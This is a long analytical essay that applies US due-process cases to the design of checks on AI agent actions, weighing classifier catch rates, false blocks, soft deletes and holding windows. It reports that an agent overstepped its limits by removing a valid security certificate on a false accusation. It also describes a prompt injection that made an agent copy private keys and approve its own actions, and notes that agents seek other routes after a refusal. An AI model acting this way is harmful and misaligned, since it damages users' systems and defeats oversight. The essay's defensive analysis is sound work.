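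The 58.6% overstates how often the agency was wrong because, as one of the justices pointed out to Earls, the people with the strongest cases were the most likely to appeal. But dividing reversals by all terminations assumes that everyone who didn't appeal had been treated correctly. Some had gone back to work and had no reason to object, while others may have been too ill or discouraged to continue. In Michigan, the full extent of the false fraud findings emerged only when the agency also reviewed cases that claimants hadn't appealed.

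The 3.3% also leaves out mistakes that the agency corrected at reconsideration, which made up about three-quarters of all reversals. Powell excluded them because reconsideration took a median of only two months, so those people went without money for much less time. This is a sensible way to estimate serious harm, but 12.2% is a better measure of how often the first decision was wrong.

Even a reversal did not prove that the agency had made a mistake on the evidence it had, because recipients could submit new evidence at any stage, and about 30% to 40% of appealed cases included a new medical examination. Powell therefore treated the reversal rates as relevant but not decisive. His caution is reasonable, but if an oral hearing prompts people to produce evidence that the file lacked, that is a reason to hold it earlier.

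The right rate to use in the inequality depends on how many people would ask for a prior hearing. Suppose each hearing costs $500 and each wrongful termination does $5,000 of harm. If only the people who already appeal would ask, and hearings would prevent the errors that appeals now correct, the average hearing is worth 0.586 × 5,000 = $2,930. If everyone would ask and the hearings found no further errors, it is worth only 0.033 × 5,000 = $165. Prior hearings therefore looked too expensive largely because Powell predicted that most people would ask for them. He had no figures to support that prediction, and he did not consider that hearings for more people might also uncover more mistakes.

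### Back payment and a foreclosed house

Bork went further than Powell and put the costs and benefits of prior hearings in dollars. He estimated that the 1,101 workers who won at hearings had gone without an average of $1,842 each. Since the government repaid this money, he counted only the loss of its use, which at 8% interest came to $147 a worker, or about $162,000 in all. He put the cost of prior hearings at $15 million to $25 million a year, so at the $20 million midpoint the government would spend $122 to save deserving workers $1.

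The ratio depends heavily on the assumption that the workers lost only interest. If hearings prevented all 1,101 errors, they would be worth $20 million once the average harm reached about $18,000 a worker, roughly ten times the sum withheld. Losing a house might do that much harm to one family, but the average would be that high only if many of the 1,101 workers suffered something comparable. The $20 million was also the government's estimate. Powell noted that the parties disagreed widely about the cost and concluded only that it would not be insubstantial.

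He did share Bork's premise that repayment would repair most of the harm. If an agency can return what it took, a wrongful termination causes only a temporary loss, so reversibility lowers L and a later hearing may be enough. Other income can also help keep the loss temporary by supporting the person until repayment.

Justice William Brennan, who had written the Court's opinion in *Goldberg*, dissented, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall. Brennan called it speculative to assume that disabled workers would suffer only a limited loss. He inferred that Congress presumed they needed the benefit, because it had provided it without a test of need. He also noted that after the Eldridges' benefit stopped, a lender had reportedly foreclosed on their home and creditors had repossessed their furniture, forcing the parents and children to sleep in one bed.

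Earls had told the Court that Eldridge "can't go buy his house back". The justices pressed him on whether the benefit would have saved it. He first seemed to agree that the family would have lost the house anyway, then said he had misunderstood and that the benefit would have covered the payments. When asked whether any court had made a finding on this, he named none. The foreclosure is therefore weaker evidence about Eldridge's own case than it appears in the dissent, but it is still an example of a loss that back payment cannot restore, as with the flat of the tenant whose housing benefit an agency wrongly stopped.

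Powell's opinion contains some support for Brennan's view. To establish that the Court could hear the case, Powell accepted that Eldridge had at least a plausible claim that back payment would not fully compensate him. He also cited 1965 figures showing that half of disabled workers' families had no more than $940 in cash, stocks and bonds. That is about half the average amount that Bork said the government had wrongly withheld. Many families could not have lived on their savings until a hearing.

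The strongest evidence on Powell's side concerned the poorest recipients. About 480,000 of the two million disabled workers on Social Security also received Supplemental Security Income, a separate means-tested benefit that already offered a hearing before payments stopped. This protected some of the people with the most to lose, but it did less for a family with a mortgage and an income just too high to qualify.

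### Permanent loss in Santosky v. Kramer

In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same three factors to a loss that no payment could repair. New York law allowed a judge to end parents' rights to a child they had neglected. The parents could then never regain custody of the child, visit the child or communicate with the child. The state had to prove neglect only by a "fair preponderance of the evidence", meaning that neglect was more likely than not.

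John and Annie Santosky had three children in foster care, including one whom officials had removed three days after his birth. Officials failed to end the couple's parental rights in 1976, then tried again in 1978 and succeeded. The Santoskys had received a hearing before the loss, which is what Eldridge wanted, and New York also provided lawyers for parents who could not afford one. They objected that the judge could take their children permanently without being sure enough of the facts.

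The Court agreed by five votes to four, with Powell in the majority. It required "clear and convincing evidence", a standard between a preponderance of the evidence and the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal trials. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that "Few forms of state action are both so severe and so irreversible." The Court already required this standard before the government could deport someone or commit them to a psychiatric hospital, both of which can be reversed at least to some degree.

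The risk of error was also high. The law's standards were vague, and many of the parents were poor or belonged to minorities, which left room for a judge's prejudices. The state had experts and far more money. Since it already had custody of the children, it could influence the facts in dispute, such as how often the parents visited. It could also try again after losing, as it had with the Santoskys, and parents who won could not prevent another attempt.

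Unlike adding a hearing, changing the standard of proof usually makes one kind of mistake rarer and the opposite mistake more common. If a judge needs more certainty to end parental rights, more unfit parents will keep them. The Court compared the harm of wrongly leaving those rights in place, which keeps the child in an "uneasy status quo", usually in foster care, with the harm of wrongly ending them, which needlessly destroys a family.

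A short calculation shows why this difference calls for more certainty. Let r be the probability that the parents are unfit, L the harm of wrongly ending their rights, and M the harm of wrongly leaving those rights in place. Ending the rights does less expected harm than leaving them in place only if (1 − r) × L is less than r × M, which means r must exceed L ÷ (L + M). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5, which is the preponderance standard. If wrongly ending the rights is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. The Court gave no numbers, and "clear and convincing" has no agreed percentage, but the Court's argument has the same structure.

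The government's interest did little to offset this. Until the parents were shown to be unfit, the state shared their interest in an accurate decision. A higher standard of proof also required no extra hearings or staff. Thirty-five states already used one, with no apparent effect on the speed or cost of their proceedings, and New York itself required clear and convincing evidence for traffic offences. The low cost makes *Santosky* an easier case than *Mathews* in one respect, so permanence alone may not explain the different result.

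Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, argued that the majority should have judged New York's procedures as a whole. The state had spent years trying to reunite the family and gave parents many other protections, which might make up for a lower standard of proof. His argument has some basis in *Mathews*, where the quality of the existing procedure was a reason not to add a hearing. The majority replied that notice, lawyers and hearings give the judge information, but only the standard of proof sets how certain the judge must be before acting.

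## The balancing test applied to an agent's action

In *Mathews* and *Santosky*, the government both made the decision and wanted the result. An AI agent usually acts for a private principal and sometimes harms a stranger in doing so, as Andrew's agent did at the gym. The U.S. Supreme Court has adapted the three factors to disputes between private parties, in a case where a man suing over a fist fight had a claim placed on the other man's house.

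### A house in Connecticut

In March 1988, John DiGiovanni was preparing to sue Brian Doehr for assault. He asked a Connecticut court to attach Doehr's home for $75,000, which meant placing a legal claim on the house to cover any damages he won. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), his supporting statement was five one-sentence paragraphs long. He swore that Doehr had assaulted him and broken his wrist, and gave his opinion that these facts were sufficient. A judge approved the attachment without hearing from Doehr, and a sheriff carried it out four days later. Doehr received notice and the right to a hearing only after that.

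All nine justices agreed that this violated due process. Doehr could still live in the house, but an attachment makes a home harder to sell, damages the owner's credit and can put a mortgage in technical default. The Court held that temporary or partial losses like these were enough to require protection. It also considered the risk of error high, because the judge had read only one side's account of a fight, which is harder to establish from documents than an unpaid debt.

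The third factor changed most. In *Mathews* it was the government's interest, but Connecticut was not seeking anything from Doehr for itself, so the Court gave "principal attention" to DiGiovanni's interest and treated the state's as secondary. DiGiovanni had no existing claim on the house, and he did not allege that Doehr was about to sell or mortgage it. Such a threat might have justified attaching the house before a hearing, since waiting could have left DiGiovanni with nothing to collect. Without one, he had little to lose by waiting. Connecticut also could not justify skipping the earlier hearing by its expense, because the state already promised a prompt hearing afterwards.

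### The three factors for an agent

For an agent's action, the private interest is the loss to whoever the action harms, whether that is the principal or someone else. *Doehr* supports counting what people lose while they wait for a correction, even if they eventually get everything back.

The risk of error becomes the chance that the action is wrong and the share of wrong actions that a safeguard would catch. An action can be wrong because the principal did not authorise it, or because it wrongs someone else even though the principal authorised it. A checkpoint that only compares a tool call with the principal's instructions will tend to miss the second kind, like a judge who reads only DiGiovanni's statement. Anthropic's classifier works largely this way, and it might well have let Maria's agent cancel Tom's seat, since she had asked the agent to cancel the trip.

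The third factor becomes the principal's interest in acting without the safeguard. It includes the cost of checking, the delay, and the value lost when the safeguard blocks a correct action. As in *Doehr*, much depends on whether the opportunity to act will disappear. An agent cutting off an intruder's access to a network has a good reason not to wait, but an agent tidying an inbox usually doesn't. A firm that already reviews every action afterwards can't claim that reviewing first would take extra reviewer time. If it reviews only the actions that people complain about, reviewing all of them beforehand would take more time.

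*Doehr* does not give the gym customer a constitutional claim. The Constitution applied in that case because DiGiovanni needed a judge and a sheriff to attach the house, but no state official was involved when Andrew's agent used the gym's API. For private agents, the balancing test is a way to think about good practice.

### The value of one check

The inequality for benefit hearings compared the probability of error with and without a safeguard. Experiments on agents usually measure a catch rate instead, so it is easier to write the net value of checking one proposed action as

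p × q × L − c − (1 − p) × f × B

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Error probability: the chance that the proposed action is wrong |
| q | Catch rate: the share of wrong actions that the safeguard stops |
| L | Unrecoverable loss: what a wrong action costs after any restoration or compensation |
| c | Review cost: the cost of checking one action, including the delay |
| f | False-block rate: the share of correct actions that the safeguard stops |
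| B | Cost of a false block |

Here q is the safeguard's catch rate, whereas in the earlier inequality it was the probability of error that remained with the safeguard in place. The safeguard lowers the probability of error from p to p × (1 − q), a reduction of p × q. Multiplying that reduction by L gives the average loss prevented, and the other two terms are the costs.

Suppose one in every 1,000 deletions that an agent proposes is wrong, checking a deletion costs $2, and no safeguard blocks a correct one. These assumptions are illustrative. Only the catch rates were measured, in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. The table shows what each safeguard is worth before subtracting the $2.

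| Safeguard | Catch rate | Value if L is $5,000 | Value if L is $200,000 | L needed to cover $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 13.6% | $0.68 | $27.20 | about $14,700 |
| A classifier alone | 89% | $4.45 | $178 | about $2,250 |
| A person added after the classifier | 0.57% | $0.03 | $1.14 | $351,000 |

With $5,000 at stake, only the classifier is worth its cost. With $200,000 at stake, either the classifier or a person is easily worth the cost, but adding a person after the classifier is not. Of the 1,053 planted commands, the testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding them is worth $200 × 6 ÷ 1,053, or about $1.14. The value of a review therefore depends on which other safeguards the principal already has.

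Assuming that both kinds of check cost $2 is also unrealistic. A classifier adds a little computing to each call, which probably costs much less. A person paid $60 an hour costs $2 for two minutes, enough time to read a prompt but perhaps not to find out whether a backup exists. A ten-minute check would cost $10. With $200,000 at stake, it would be worth adding after the classifier if it caught at least 5% of all wrong deletions, which is about 45% of those the classifier missed. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, but they were answering routine prompts, and nobody has measured what a ten-minute check would catch.

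### Why the rates may not transfer

The same classifier's catch rate has varied across tests. It blocked 89% of the planted commands but 83% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

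An independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. Across 253 actions that changed something, the classifier missed significantly more than the 17% Anthropic had reported, especially because it did not monitor file edits, and it cannot catch damage done through a route it does not monitor. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, but a principal who gives vague instructions should probably still assume a catch rate below 89%.

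The error probability is just as uncertain and matters as much. If one deletion in 10,000 is wrong rather than one in 1,000, the classifier is worth only 45 cents when $5,000 is at stake. A principal could estimate p from its own logs, though a rare error may take many thousands of actions to appear.

### The cost of false blocks

Setting f to zero overstates the value of every safeguard. In the example, correct deletions outnumber wrong ones by 999 to one, so even a low false-block rate can be expensive. When $5,000 is at stake, the classifier is worth $2.45 per deletion after its $2 cost. If each false block wastes $50 worth of time, a false-block rate of 4.9% cancels that benefit. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic reported for its employees' agents, false blocks would cost only about 20 cents per deletion.

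A safeguard with a higher catch rate can therefore be worse overall. If the screening model in Yan's experiment had blocked everything it flagged, its catch rate would have been 100%, but it would also have blocked three of the 11 required actions, a false-block rate of 27%. With $5,000 at stake and a false block costing $10, a safeguard with these rates would be worth 28 cents per action after subtracting the $2 cost of the check. One with an 89% catch rate and a 0.4% false-block rate would be worth $2.41. However, 11 actions are too few to estimate the false-block rate reliably.

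Stricter instructions to a model can have the same drawback. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate mobile phones and must answer permission pop-ups. A four-step prompt telling the agent to deny anything not strictly necessary nearly eliminated excessive permissions, but the agents also granted far fewer legitimate ones. A milder, one-sentence prompt preserved most legitimate permissions with Gemini and Qwen, but reduced them with GPT and Doubao. A principal who changes models may therefore change the false-block rate even if the instructions stay the same.

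An experiment can measure both rates only if it includes correct and wrong actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses this design, with 80 volunteers making 960 decisions about unsafe and legitimate requests. Two of its four interfaces present the same facts but organise them differently, so comparing them can separate the effect of better organisation from that of more information.

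### Backups, permissions and checkpoints

A checkpoint lowers the expected loss by raising the catch rate. A principal can also lower it with backups, which reduce L, and with narrower permissions, which reduce p by making some wrong actions impossible.

Suppose again that one deletion in 1,000 is wrong and that each wrong deletion loses $200,000, for an expected loss of $200 per deletion. A soft delete that lets the principal recover everything in 95% of cases lowers the average loss from a wrong deletion to $10,000, which saves $190 per deletion. A narrower credential that prevents nine out of ten wrong deletions saves $180, and the classifier saves $178. These figures are close only because of the inputs, and the three safeguards fail in different ways. A soft delete doesn't block any actions or require anyone to spot the mistake beforehand, but it can't recall a leaked document. A narrow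 credential works even if the model misreads its instructions, but it may also block useful work.

The savings also overlap. Once the soft delete is in place, the classifier is worth only $8.90 per deletion, and review by a person alone is worth only $1.36, which no longer covers its $2 cost. A principal who sets up reliable recovery first may find many approval prompts unnecessary.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend running the agent in an isolated process, restricting its file and network access, and limiting how often it calls APIs and how much it spends. A spending cap lowers L directly, since an agent with a $500 budget can't waste $5,000. The cap also limits the damage from a series of actions that each look harmless, which the formula misses because it values one action at a time. Tighter limits make the agent less useful,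 so they suggest looking for the tightest ones that still let it finish its task.

Willison gives a reason to prefer these limits to a better classifier. A malicious software package could include instructions for an agent to run an ordinary-looking command before testing the code, and that command could send the user's data to an attacker. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and wants agents to run without access to data or tools that could cause harm. If the catch rate for an attack is close to zero, changing p or L is the only way to reduce the expected loss.

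*Doehr* suggests another way to lower the loss to an affected person. Connecticut did not require DiGiovanni to post a bond that would have compensated Doehr for a wrongful attachment. A principal could provide a deposit or insurance for the people its agent might harm. This would move the loss to the party that chose to act, but only for losses that money can repair.

### Magentic-UI's action guard

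Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft whose checkpoint responds to reversibility. The agent can browse the web, run code and handle files. Developers give each type of action one of three labels:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The guard asks the user to approve or reject it.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling a page. The action runs automatically.
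- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model judges whether the user needs to approve it.

This design uses the model's judgement where a fixed label would work worst. For example, a click may open a menu or complete a purchase, depending on the page. But if a developer wrongly labels an action as never irreversible, the guard never checks it.

Twelve people tried the prototype for an hour each, with tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought the guard should not have asked before the agent added an item to the shopping cart, which is easy to undo. Four approved of asking before riskier steps such as payments, and two liked having more prompts than necessary. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no. The study is too small to establish a false-alarm rate, but it suggests that users will resent prompts about actions they could easily reverse.

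Mozannar and colleagues also ran 24 attack scenarios, and none succeeded with the default settings. They can't credit the guard alone for this, because the agent also ran in isolated containers, used a browser without the user's logins and needed approval for its plans. When they disabled the protections and planted instructions in a web page, they could make the agent copy private keys, or log in to Magentic-UI's own web interface and approve its own actions. Approval therefore has to come through an account or device that the agent can't control.

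### A gate on destructive calls

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test of how agents respond when their work is wrongly blamed for a problem. In each of 365 tasks, the agent either inherits correct work or completes and verifies the work itself. It then encounters a false claim, in a message or a file, that this work caused a later failure. The agent can't access the system containing the facts that would disprove the claim, so it should keep the work and ask for evidence.

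In one task, a manager blames a website's approved security certificate for a fault. No replacement exists, so removing it would disable secure connections. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway. The researchers measured the damage by replaying 60 secure connection attempts, all of which fail without the certificate.

One study tested three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses. It measured over-correction, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work.

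| Safeguard | How it works | Over-correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can act freely | 41.9% | |
| Evidence rule | Written instructions require new, checkable evidence before any reversal of verified work | 13.2% | 69% |
| Irreversible-action gate | The harness withholds destructive calls until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 11.9% | 72% |
| Live-signal gate | The same gate, activated only when the recent transcript shows signs of a mistaken confession or ignored evidence | 10.8% | 74% |

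The gate on destructive calls cut over-correction by about 72%, but the written rule did almost as well. This is somewhat surprising, because a written instruction failed completely in the inbox deletion. The rule specified what evidence the agent should look for, and it also reduced false confessions more than either gate did. But a written rule can still disappear when the harness condenses the model's text. A principal can use both, since the rule makes the agent less likely to propose a wrong action and the gate stops some of the wrong actions it still proposes.

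The main results do not show how often these safeguards would block or delay justified reversals in ordinary work. Every accusation in the test was false, so blocking a reversal was never a mistake, and a gate that refused all reversals would have scored perfectly. Real complaints about an agent's work are often correct. If the certificate had been faulty, the gate might have delayed the repair while the site stayed broken. Mao and colleagues suggest adding justified accusations to future tests, which would let them measure false blocks. The 41.9% figure is also too high to use as an everyday error rate, because they designed the tasks to provoke this failure.

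### Rules that sort actions into tiers

Since checking every action is expensive, most published rules let some actions run and stop or question others.

| Rule | Runs automatically | Goes to a person | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues' action guard | Never irreversible, or cleared by the judge | Always irreversible, or flagged by the judge | Only what the user rejects |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Calls the classifier allows | Cases where the agent asks for permission, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Calls the classifier rejects, with some categories it should never approve |
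| Huang and Zhou's approval gate | Actions on a list of low-risk actions | Everything on neither list | Actions on a list of dangerous actions |

Huang and Zhou check the list of dangerous actions first, so a careless entry on the other list can't override it. They sort actions by reversibility and possible damage. This would let an agent delete an old lunch menu but not place a ruinous order, whereas a test of reversibility alone would block the deletion and allow the order. Finer categories reduce mistakes but take more work to maintain.

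Auto mode's firmest block is on sending code or secrets to an outside destination. If the classifier blocks this, the user can't approve it and has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A complete ban has a catch rate and a false-block rate of 100%, so it is worthwhile only if p × L exceeds (1 − p) × B, ignoring the small effort of enforcing it. A ban therefore suits actions that are rarely legitimate or that the user can easily do another way.

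The automatic tier tends to grow as users get tired of prompts. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same as allowing everything. Auto mode now ignores rules that broad, so the classifier still checks those commands.

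Unlike these three rules, Waghmare and Sufi's has a separate tier for acting first and notifying someone afterwards. It covers only calls whose effects the principal can exactly reverse. That restriction makes sense because a notice reduces the loss only if the recipient can still act on it. But their notice goes to the principal. If an action affects someone else, as Tom's cancellation did, the principal may see no problem, and the person who could object isn't told.

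### The case for mandatory prior review

These rules are voluntary. The argument for requiring principals to have certain actions reviewed before their agents take them has five premises:

1. Agents sometimes propose wrong actions that nobody has identified in advance.
2. Some of these actions cause losses that no later process can repair.
3. A prior review would catch a useful share of them.
4. For actions with large possible losses, the review would cost less than the harm it prevents.
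5. Principals will not provide enough review voluntarily when other people bear the loss.

Improvements in models won't necessarily make a rule written for today's agents unnecessary, because a large potential loss justifies a check even when errors are very rare. With $200,000 at stake, a $2 check that catches 89% of errors is worthwhile as long as at least one action in 89,000 is wrong. Better models also do not make errors rare in every situation. Mao and colleagues found that strong models often damaged correct work after finding the evidence that supported it.

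One objection to the premise about irreparable loss is that principals should make actions recoverable instead of reviewing them. That is often better for databases, where a soft delete would prevent most of the harm with little effort, but it doesn't work for a disclosed secret or a lost home. Principals also can't rely on a quick human response to contain the harm. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. Still, the objection means the argument should apply only to losses that remain after the principal has taken reasonable steps to make recovery possible.

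The results from Anthropic's testers count against the claim that review catches a useful share of wrong actions. A law that required a person to click "approve" might prevent about one dangerous command in seven and give everyone else false confidence. Supporters can answer that a review need not consist of a click, or even involve a person at first. They should then ask for a requirement that sets a catch rate and a false-block rate, tested on the kind of action in question, instead of one that only requires someone's signature. Automated checks would also need help with wrongs to other people, because the affected person may be the only one who knows the decisive fact.

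Businesses will object to the cost of review, especially if an agent takes thousands of actions a day. Limiting the rule to large losses avoids much of that cost. In the example, a person's two-minute check pays for itself only when more than about $14,700 is at stake, and most tool calls fall far below that. It is harder to identify the serious calls beforehand. A request to delete a test volume and one to delete a live database may differ only in an ID. A principal who can't tell them apart will have to review both or, better, give the agent a credential that can't access the live database.

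The last objection is that principals already have reasons to be careful, including their reputation and the risk of a lawsuit. These may be enough when the principal bears most of the loss. But if a wrong action would cost $20,000 and the principal would bear only $2,000 of that, a person's check is worth $2.72 to everyone together and only 27 cents to the principal, who will skip it to save the $2 it costs. Liability could give the principal enough reason to check, without a review requirement, if injured people could discover what had happened and recover their losses. The gym customer and Tom would have had difficulty doing either, so the case for requiring prior review is strongest where the person who would be harmed can't see the agent, can't refuse its use and has little chance of compensation.

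## Review before, during or after the action

A requirement for prior review does not by itself determine how much of the review must happen before the agent acts. A short check beforehand can prevent more harm than a thorough one afterwards, because some of the harm soon becomes permanent.

Suppose a five-minute check before an agency stops a benefit would catch 30% of wrongful decisions, and a full hearing three months later would catch 90%. By the time of the hearing, evictions and debts have made 80% of the loss permanent. The check alone prevents 30% of the total loss, and the hearing alone prevents 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. Using both prevents 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 42.6%, if the hearing catches the same share of the mistakes that the check missed. The hearing alone would prevent more loss than the check alone only if more than a third of the loss were still repairable when it took place.

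### A short answer before dismissal

In November 1980, Cleveland's Board of Education dismissed James Loudermill, a security guard, by letter, without asking him about a 1968 grand larceny conviction it had found. He had stated on his job application that he had no felony convictions. The U.S. Supreme Court decided his case in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), together with that of Richard Donnelly, a bus mechanic whom another Ohio school board had fired for failing an eye examination. Ohio law allowed the boards to dismiss the men only for good cause and gave them a right to appeal afterwards.

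Both men had a plausible answer. Loudermill said at his appeal that he had thought his conviction was for a lesser offence, and he had received only a suspended sentence and a fine. Donnelly's job was to repair school buses, and the examination he failed concerned driving them.

The Court held that before dismissing such an employee, a public employer must state the charges, explain its evidence and let the employee answer, in person or in writing. This exchange only has to establish whether there are reasonable grounds for the dismissal, because a full hearing follows. The Court added that even when the facts are clear, dismissal may be the wrong response. An employee has the best chance of persuading the employer of this before it acts.

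An agent can follow the same pattern by pausing briefly before it acts and leaving the fuller review for later. Before stopping a tenant's benefit, the housing agency's agent could send the tenant its reason and the supporting document, then wait for a reply. An official would spend a few minutes deciding whether the reply raised a real doubt. If it did, the agency would keep paying until somebody had examined the whole file. Otherwise the payments would stop, and the tenant could still have a full hearing.

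A short reply works less well when the dispute depends on whom to believe. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed with the result, thought employees in such cases should be able to question the witnesses before losing their wages. He also worried about the wait for the later hearing. Loudermill's appeal took nine months, which the Court did not consider unconstitutional in itself. Donnelly got his job back after about eleven months, but without back pay. Marshall pointed out that an employer who must keep paying wages until the decision has a reason to decide quickly, and loses that reason if only the employee suffers from the delay. The housing agency would likewise save money with every week of delay if it stopped paying at once.

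### Acting first in an emergency

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold storage warehouse and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy unfit food at once. The warehouse company refused. Before the U.S. Supreme Court, in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months in storage and the city had ample time for a hearing. Destroying the barrels would also destroy the owner's evidence that the food was good.

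The Court ruled for the city. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the food had been unfit. The Court also doubted that the city could safely leave the barrels in place, since somebody would have to guard them, perhaps for a long time.

This reasoning is a weak basis for letting an agent destroy things. Guarding barrels was expensive, but a bank can freeze a transfer and an administrator can isolate a suspicious file at almost no cost. The company's point about evidence also applies to data, because deleting a file destroys the best evidence of whether it was dangerous. A principal should therefore limit an agent that acts before review to temporary measures that contain the danger and leave everything intact. Similarly, the Court in *Loudermill* recommended suspending employees with pay if they might be dangerous at work.

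The duty to justify the act afterwards is worth copying. The 1908 opinion quotes a Massachusetts ruling about a horse that officials killed because they thought it had glanders, a contagious disease. The officials could kill the horse without a hearing, but the state could not make the owner bear the loss without one. An organisation whose agent freezes a customer's account should likewise have to show that it had good grounds, and pay for the harm if it did not. The freeze should also expire on a set date unless a person renews it. Otherwise the organisation could leave the account frozen indefinitely while the customer waits.

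### Notice long enough to use

In March 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to remove Venezuelans whom the government considered members of the gang Tren de Aragua. On 17 April, officials gave detainees in Texas removal notices and, according to the detainees, told them they would leave "tonight or tomorrow". The Supreme Court blocked the removals shortly before 1 a.m. on 19 April.

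In *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (May 2025), the U.S. Supreme Court said that detainees need enough time and information to contact a lawyer, file a petition and pursue relief. It found that about 24 hours' notice, with no information about how to object, was not enough. The Court gave the detainees' interests particular weight because the government had said elsewhere that it could not bring back someone it had wrongly deported to a prison in El Salvador. It left a lower court to decide how much notice would be enough.

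The government then changed its notice to allow seven days and explain how to object in a language the detainee understood. The detainees wanted 30 days. A panel of the Fifth Circuit (2025), the region's federal appeals court, accepted seven on the limited evidence it had, partly because an ordinary removal hearing can take place ten days after notice. It acknowledged that the time needed depends on how many detainees are looking for lawyers at once. Judge Irma Carrillo Ramirez disagreed that seven days was enough. One of the few groups offering free lawyers to detained immigrants in Texas had a waiting list of one to four weeks, and even detainees who already had lawyers struggled to arrange a video call within a week.

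The full appeals court set the panel's decision aside and never settled the question. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explained in *W.M.M. v. Trump* that the court could no longer help the three named detainees because the government had by then removed them all under ordinary immigration law. The Supreme Court had expressly allowed such removals. Vladeck, who writes a newsletter on the Supreme Court, said the earlier insistence on notice still mattered in practice. He wrote in August 2026 that, by every public indication, the government had removed nobody under the 1798 law since 15 March 2025.

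The order deliberately blocked one legal route and left others open. Agents often try another way after a refusal, so whoever places a hold on an agent should specify whether the hold covers the result or only the method.

An organisation should set the notice period for an agent's action by adding up the time each necessary step takes. If a letter takes three days to arrive, an advice centre has no appointment for ten days and an employer takes five to supply a document, a tenant needs at least 18 days. Agents can make these waits longer because they can issue notices much faster than people can get help. If an agent sends 500 notices in a morning and the only advice centre sees 50 people a week, the last tenant waits ten weeks. The organisation could extend the deadline or, more simply, send 50 notices a week.

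### Holding windows and staged execution

A holding window is a fixed delay during which someone can cancel an action the agent has ordered. If nobody cancels, the action goes ahead, so a correct action needs no one's attention. Railway's soft delete, for example, waits 48 hours before permanently erasing a volume.

The right length for a waiting period depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong action loses $5,000, an average of $5 per action. If people cancel 60% of the wrong actions on the first day and another 20% on the second, the first day of waiting prevents $3 of loss per action and the second prevents $1. If each day of delay costs $1.50 per action, the waiting period should last one day. This assumes that the people who could spot the mistake know about the order, so the period should start when they receive the notice. Otherwise,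 an order issued on Friday evening could take effect before anyone reads about it.

Staged execution divides the work so that people can see early results before the rest goes ahead. Suppose an agent has decided to stop benefits for 10,000 people and 3% of its decisions are wrong. If the agency carries out 100 of them first, about three people wrongly lose their benefits instead of 300. The chance that those 100 include at least one mistake is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the agency will probably learn of a mistake only if someone reports it. If half of the people wrongly cut off complain in time, the chance of at least one complaint is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. The agency should choose the 100 at random, because an agent that starts with the easiest cases will make few mistakes in them.

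The agency can also order the steps within a single action so the irreversible one comes last. To close a customer's account, for example, an agent could disable the login, tell the customer, wait, and only then delete the data. For long tasks, Reid and colleagues recommend saving the system's state at intervals so the principal can cancel the work and return to the last good version.

Review during a task is useful only if the reviewer can interrupt the task. Reid and colleagues point out that when a principal withdraws a permission partway through, the withdrawal must stop agents already at work. Checking permissions only at the start would let them continue. Stopping one agent may leave others running if it has delegated work to them.

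### Suspending only the steps that depend on the contested one

When the warehouse company refused to hand over the poultry, Chicago's officials stopped its entire business, according to its complaint. The company typically stored about $2 million worth of goods. The Supreme Court called the shutdown apparently arbitrary and indefensible, even though it let the city destroy the 47 barrels of poultry.

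A narrower hold suspends the contested step and the steps that depend on it. Suppose an employer's agent has five steps left in carrying out a dismissal when the dismissed employee objects that the charge came from a colleague's file.

| Planned step | During the challenge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block the employee's access to the payment system | Goes ahead | It limits any danger and is easy to reverse |
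| Stop the employee's wages | Suspended | It depends on the dismissal and may do lasting harm |
| Delete the employee's mailbox | Suspended | It depends on the dismissal and may destroy evidence |
| Offer the job to someone else | Suspended | It depends on the dismissal and would give another person a claim to the job |
| Pay the other staff | Goes ahead | It does not depend on the dismissal |

To do this automatically, the software needs a record of which steps rely on which. It follows those links from the contested step and suspends every step it reaches, except protective steps that the employer has approved in advance. Sometimes it first has to split a step. For example, if Tom objects to losing his seat, the airline can refund Maria's seat only after separating their bookings.

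Following the links can also miss related mistakes. If the agent confused the two employees because they share a surname, it may have made the same error in other dismissals. Those dismissals don't depend on the contested one, but the employer should suspend them too until it has checked how the agent matches people to files. A reviewer therefore needs to ask whether a challenge is about a fact in one case or about a method the agent used in many cases.

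### When the reviewer does not answer

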